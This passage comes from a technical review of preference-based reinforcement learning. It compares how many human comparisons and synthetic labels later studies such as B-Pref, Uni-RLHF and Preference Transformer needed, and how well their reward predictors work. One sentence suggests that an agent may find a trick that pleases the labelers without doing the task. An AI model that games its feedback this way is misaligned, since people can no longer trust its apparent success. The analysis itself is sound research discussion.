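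B-Pref's result on mistakes seems to conflict with the 2018 Atari tests by Ibarz and colleagues, where similar error rates did little damage in most games. But those agents had 6,800 comparisons and an expert's demonstrations, while B-Pref's walking robots had at most 2,000 comparisons and no demonstrations. Each wrong answer matters more when there are fewer comparisons and no demonstrations, which is a concern for anyone planning to rely on 700 human labels.

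In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues also tried to protect the predictor with what they took to be the 2017 safeguard, and found only marginal gains. But they changed the label, replacing a 1 with 0.95 and a 0 with 0.05, whereas Christiano and colleagues described an assumption about the judge that changes the predicted probability. The difference matters when an answer contradicts a confident prediction. If the chosen clip's predicted total is 10 lower than the other's, the answer has almost no effect under the 2017 assumption, but with softened labels it still changes the totals at about 95% of full strength. B-Pref's test is therefore weak evidence about whether the original safeguard works.

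B-Pref also found that collecting more comparisons early in training brought no big gain over spreading them evenly, so the declining label rate in the 2017 experiments was probably not essential for the robot tasks. This is consistent with the 2017 finding that collecting every Atari label before training failed, because under both of its schedules B-Pref kept collecting labels as the agent learned.

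Choosing pairs by disagreement worked better than choosing randomly on the four-legged robot, even though it led the judge that could declare ties to declare more of them. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing by disagreement made no difference on Walker and Cheetah. Those two are more like the 2017 robots, on which the technique also had mixed results.

B-Pref's reported budgets don't include the comparisons used to find good settings. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each task. For PrefPPO on the arm tasks, they chose among four intervals between batches and five batch sizes. Trying each of the 20 combinations once with 10,000 comparisons would take 200,000 in total. In B-Pref a program answers them, but people would need 167 to 278 hours at the 2017 pace. Anyone who uses such a method with human labelers has to reuse settings tuned with a program's answers.

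### When only the first agent gets a score

In all these studies, as in the 2017 one, a budget counts as sufficient if the agent trained alongside the predictor does well. McKinney and colleagues showed that this test can rank predictors in the wrong order. In their HalfCheetah experiments, longer training produced a better first agent but a predictor that was worse for training a new one.

Every predictor in that experiment learned from 2,000 comparisons, nearly three times as many as people supplied per robot in 2017. The comparisons came in 50 rounds of about 40. The agent took about 20,000 steps between rounds in the shortest training runs and about 160,000 in the longest. For each setting, the researchers trained ten predictors and then 50 new agents, five on each predictor.

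Judged by the first agent's score, 2,000 comparisons plus long training would have looked like the better of those budgets. The comparisons produced an agent that ran well, but the reward function learned from them did not reliably describe running.

McKinney and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who needs only one passable agent in one environment, since the predictor can be discarded after training. It matters to someone who later wants to train a larger network or use a better algorithm without asking people for more comparisons. If the predictor can't be reused, three agents would need three sets of 700 comparisons, or 2,100 in total.

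The 2017 robot predictors might have done better on this test than McKinney's, because a quarter of their comparisons showed untrained behavior, which is where a new agent starts, but nobody has reported testing them. The failure also isn't universal, since in a small grid world, training the first agent longer didn't noticeably hurt the new ones.

### Human and synthetic labels side by side

The 2017 paper reported that human labels on the robot tasks were between half as effective as synthetic labels and equally effective. Later studies usually compare the two at the same number of labels, which shows how far the score drops with human labels but not how many more of them would close the gap.

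Most of the later benchmarks and studies use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behavior and never acts during training. This makes human studies cheaper, because people can label everything in advance. It also removes one of the main difficulties of the 2017 experiments, which was keeping the labels up to date as the agent changed.

In the largest such comparison, *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning judged clips of walking robots, driving scenes and Atari games. Experts supplied worked examples, and the researchers discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold on test questions. On one driving task, these steps raised agreement with expert labels to 98%.

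The table shows average scores on nine sets of recorded robot movement, with three runs each. A score of 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are standard offline learning algorithms. The plain predictor resembles the 2017 one, and the transformer can take earlier moments into account.

| Learning algorithm | Predictor | True reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
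|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Plain | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Plain | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Plain | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, scores hardly changed whether or not people supplied the labels. With TD3BC, human labels lowered the score by 23 points when the predictor was a plain one, but raised it by more than 8 when it was a transformer. The labels were the same in each case, so the effect of using human labels depends heavily on the algorithm and predictor that learn from them.

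On Atari, Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five games. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| Game | True reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
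| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Yuan and colleagues write that crowd labels "consistently outperformed" synthetic ones. Crowd labels were clearly better in Breakout, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, so it would be safer to call the two kinds of label equal in those games.

The Breakout and Qbert results reverse those at OpenAI and DeepMind, where human labels failed on Qbert in 2017 and misled the Breakout agent in 2018. The recorded data may explain the difference, because an agent that learns from recordings of competent Qbert play doesn't have to discover how to finish a level and has less opportunity to find a trick that pleases the labelers. The count of 2,000 answers may also exclude those that failed the quality checks.

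The human labelers in *Preference Transformer* were researchers who knew the tasks well, but their choices often differed from the synthetic labels, which a program produced from the task's reward. In a maze, for example, a person could see that the robot was heading the right way, while the program's reward ignored direction. Simpler reward predictors did worse with human labels than with synthetic ones on some of the easier tasks, but the transformer did well with both.

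Human labels can also produce better results than a program's. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that two of three methods performed about the same with either kind of label, while the third did much worse with the program's. It concludes that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a small gap between synthetic and human labels. Agents averaged 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones across seven datasets of recorded behavior, with five runs each. Two Walker datasets account for the whole difference. On one, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, which is more than the "slight performance drop" the paper describes. On the other five datasets, human labels did about as well or slightly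 better. Two of the arm tasks have identical synthetic scores and spreads in the table, so one row may be a copying error.

### How many comparisons do control tasks take now?

Whether later results support the 2017 numbers depends mostly on the task. PEBBLE needed far larger budgets for a robot arm than for walking. Lee and colleagues allowed 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for closing a drawer, opening a window or a door, and pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. With these budgets, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward on all six tasks.

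A program supplied the labels for the 50,000 comparisons. At 3 to 5 seconds each, a person would have needed 42 to 69 hours, roughly the labeling time for all 15 scored tasks in 2017 combined. Each answer covered less behavior than in 2017 because the clips were only 10 steps long. The arm and its target also began each attempt in different positions, so the predictor had more situations to learn about.

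Human labelers make far fewer comparisons when the agent learns from recordings. *Preference Transformer* used between 100 and 1,000 human comparisons per task. Each row of the table averages four datasets, with eight runs per dataset. The arm scores are success rates, and the others use the scale from random to expert.

| Tasks | Human comparisons | True reward | Plain predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
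| Four-legged robot in a maze | 100 or 1,000 | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker | 100 or 500 | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 100 or 500 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

The plain predictor, which is closest to the 2017 design, reached 93% of the true-reward score on the arm tasks, 74% on Hopper and Walker, and 34% in the maze. With the same human answers, a better predictor reached 99% on Hopper and Walker and 84% in the maze. So a few hundred human comparisons can now be enough to train a walking robot, if someone has already recorded suitable behavior.

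The labeling times reported with these budgets don't fit the number of comparisons. The paper reports that the 500 comparisons for one group of Hopper and Walker datasets took no more than 10 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each, while the 100 comparisons for another group took one to two hours, or at least 36 seconds each. The two counts may have been switched.

Benchmarks still usually use programs as judges, and *RIME* and other later papers have adopted B-Pref's simulated judges. People still do the labeling when the goal is hard to write down, as in the 2025 drone study, where one person judged 1,000 pairs of maneuvers. Recorded data also lets researchers reuse human answers. The 2026 comparison took its Hopper and Walker labels from the *Preference Transformer* team and recruited new labelers only for the arm tasks, using four people without a robotics background. Labels are harder to reuse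 with the 2017 method, because its clips come from an agent that is still learning and differ from run to run.
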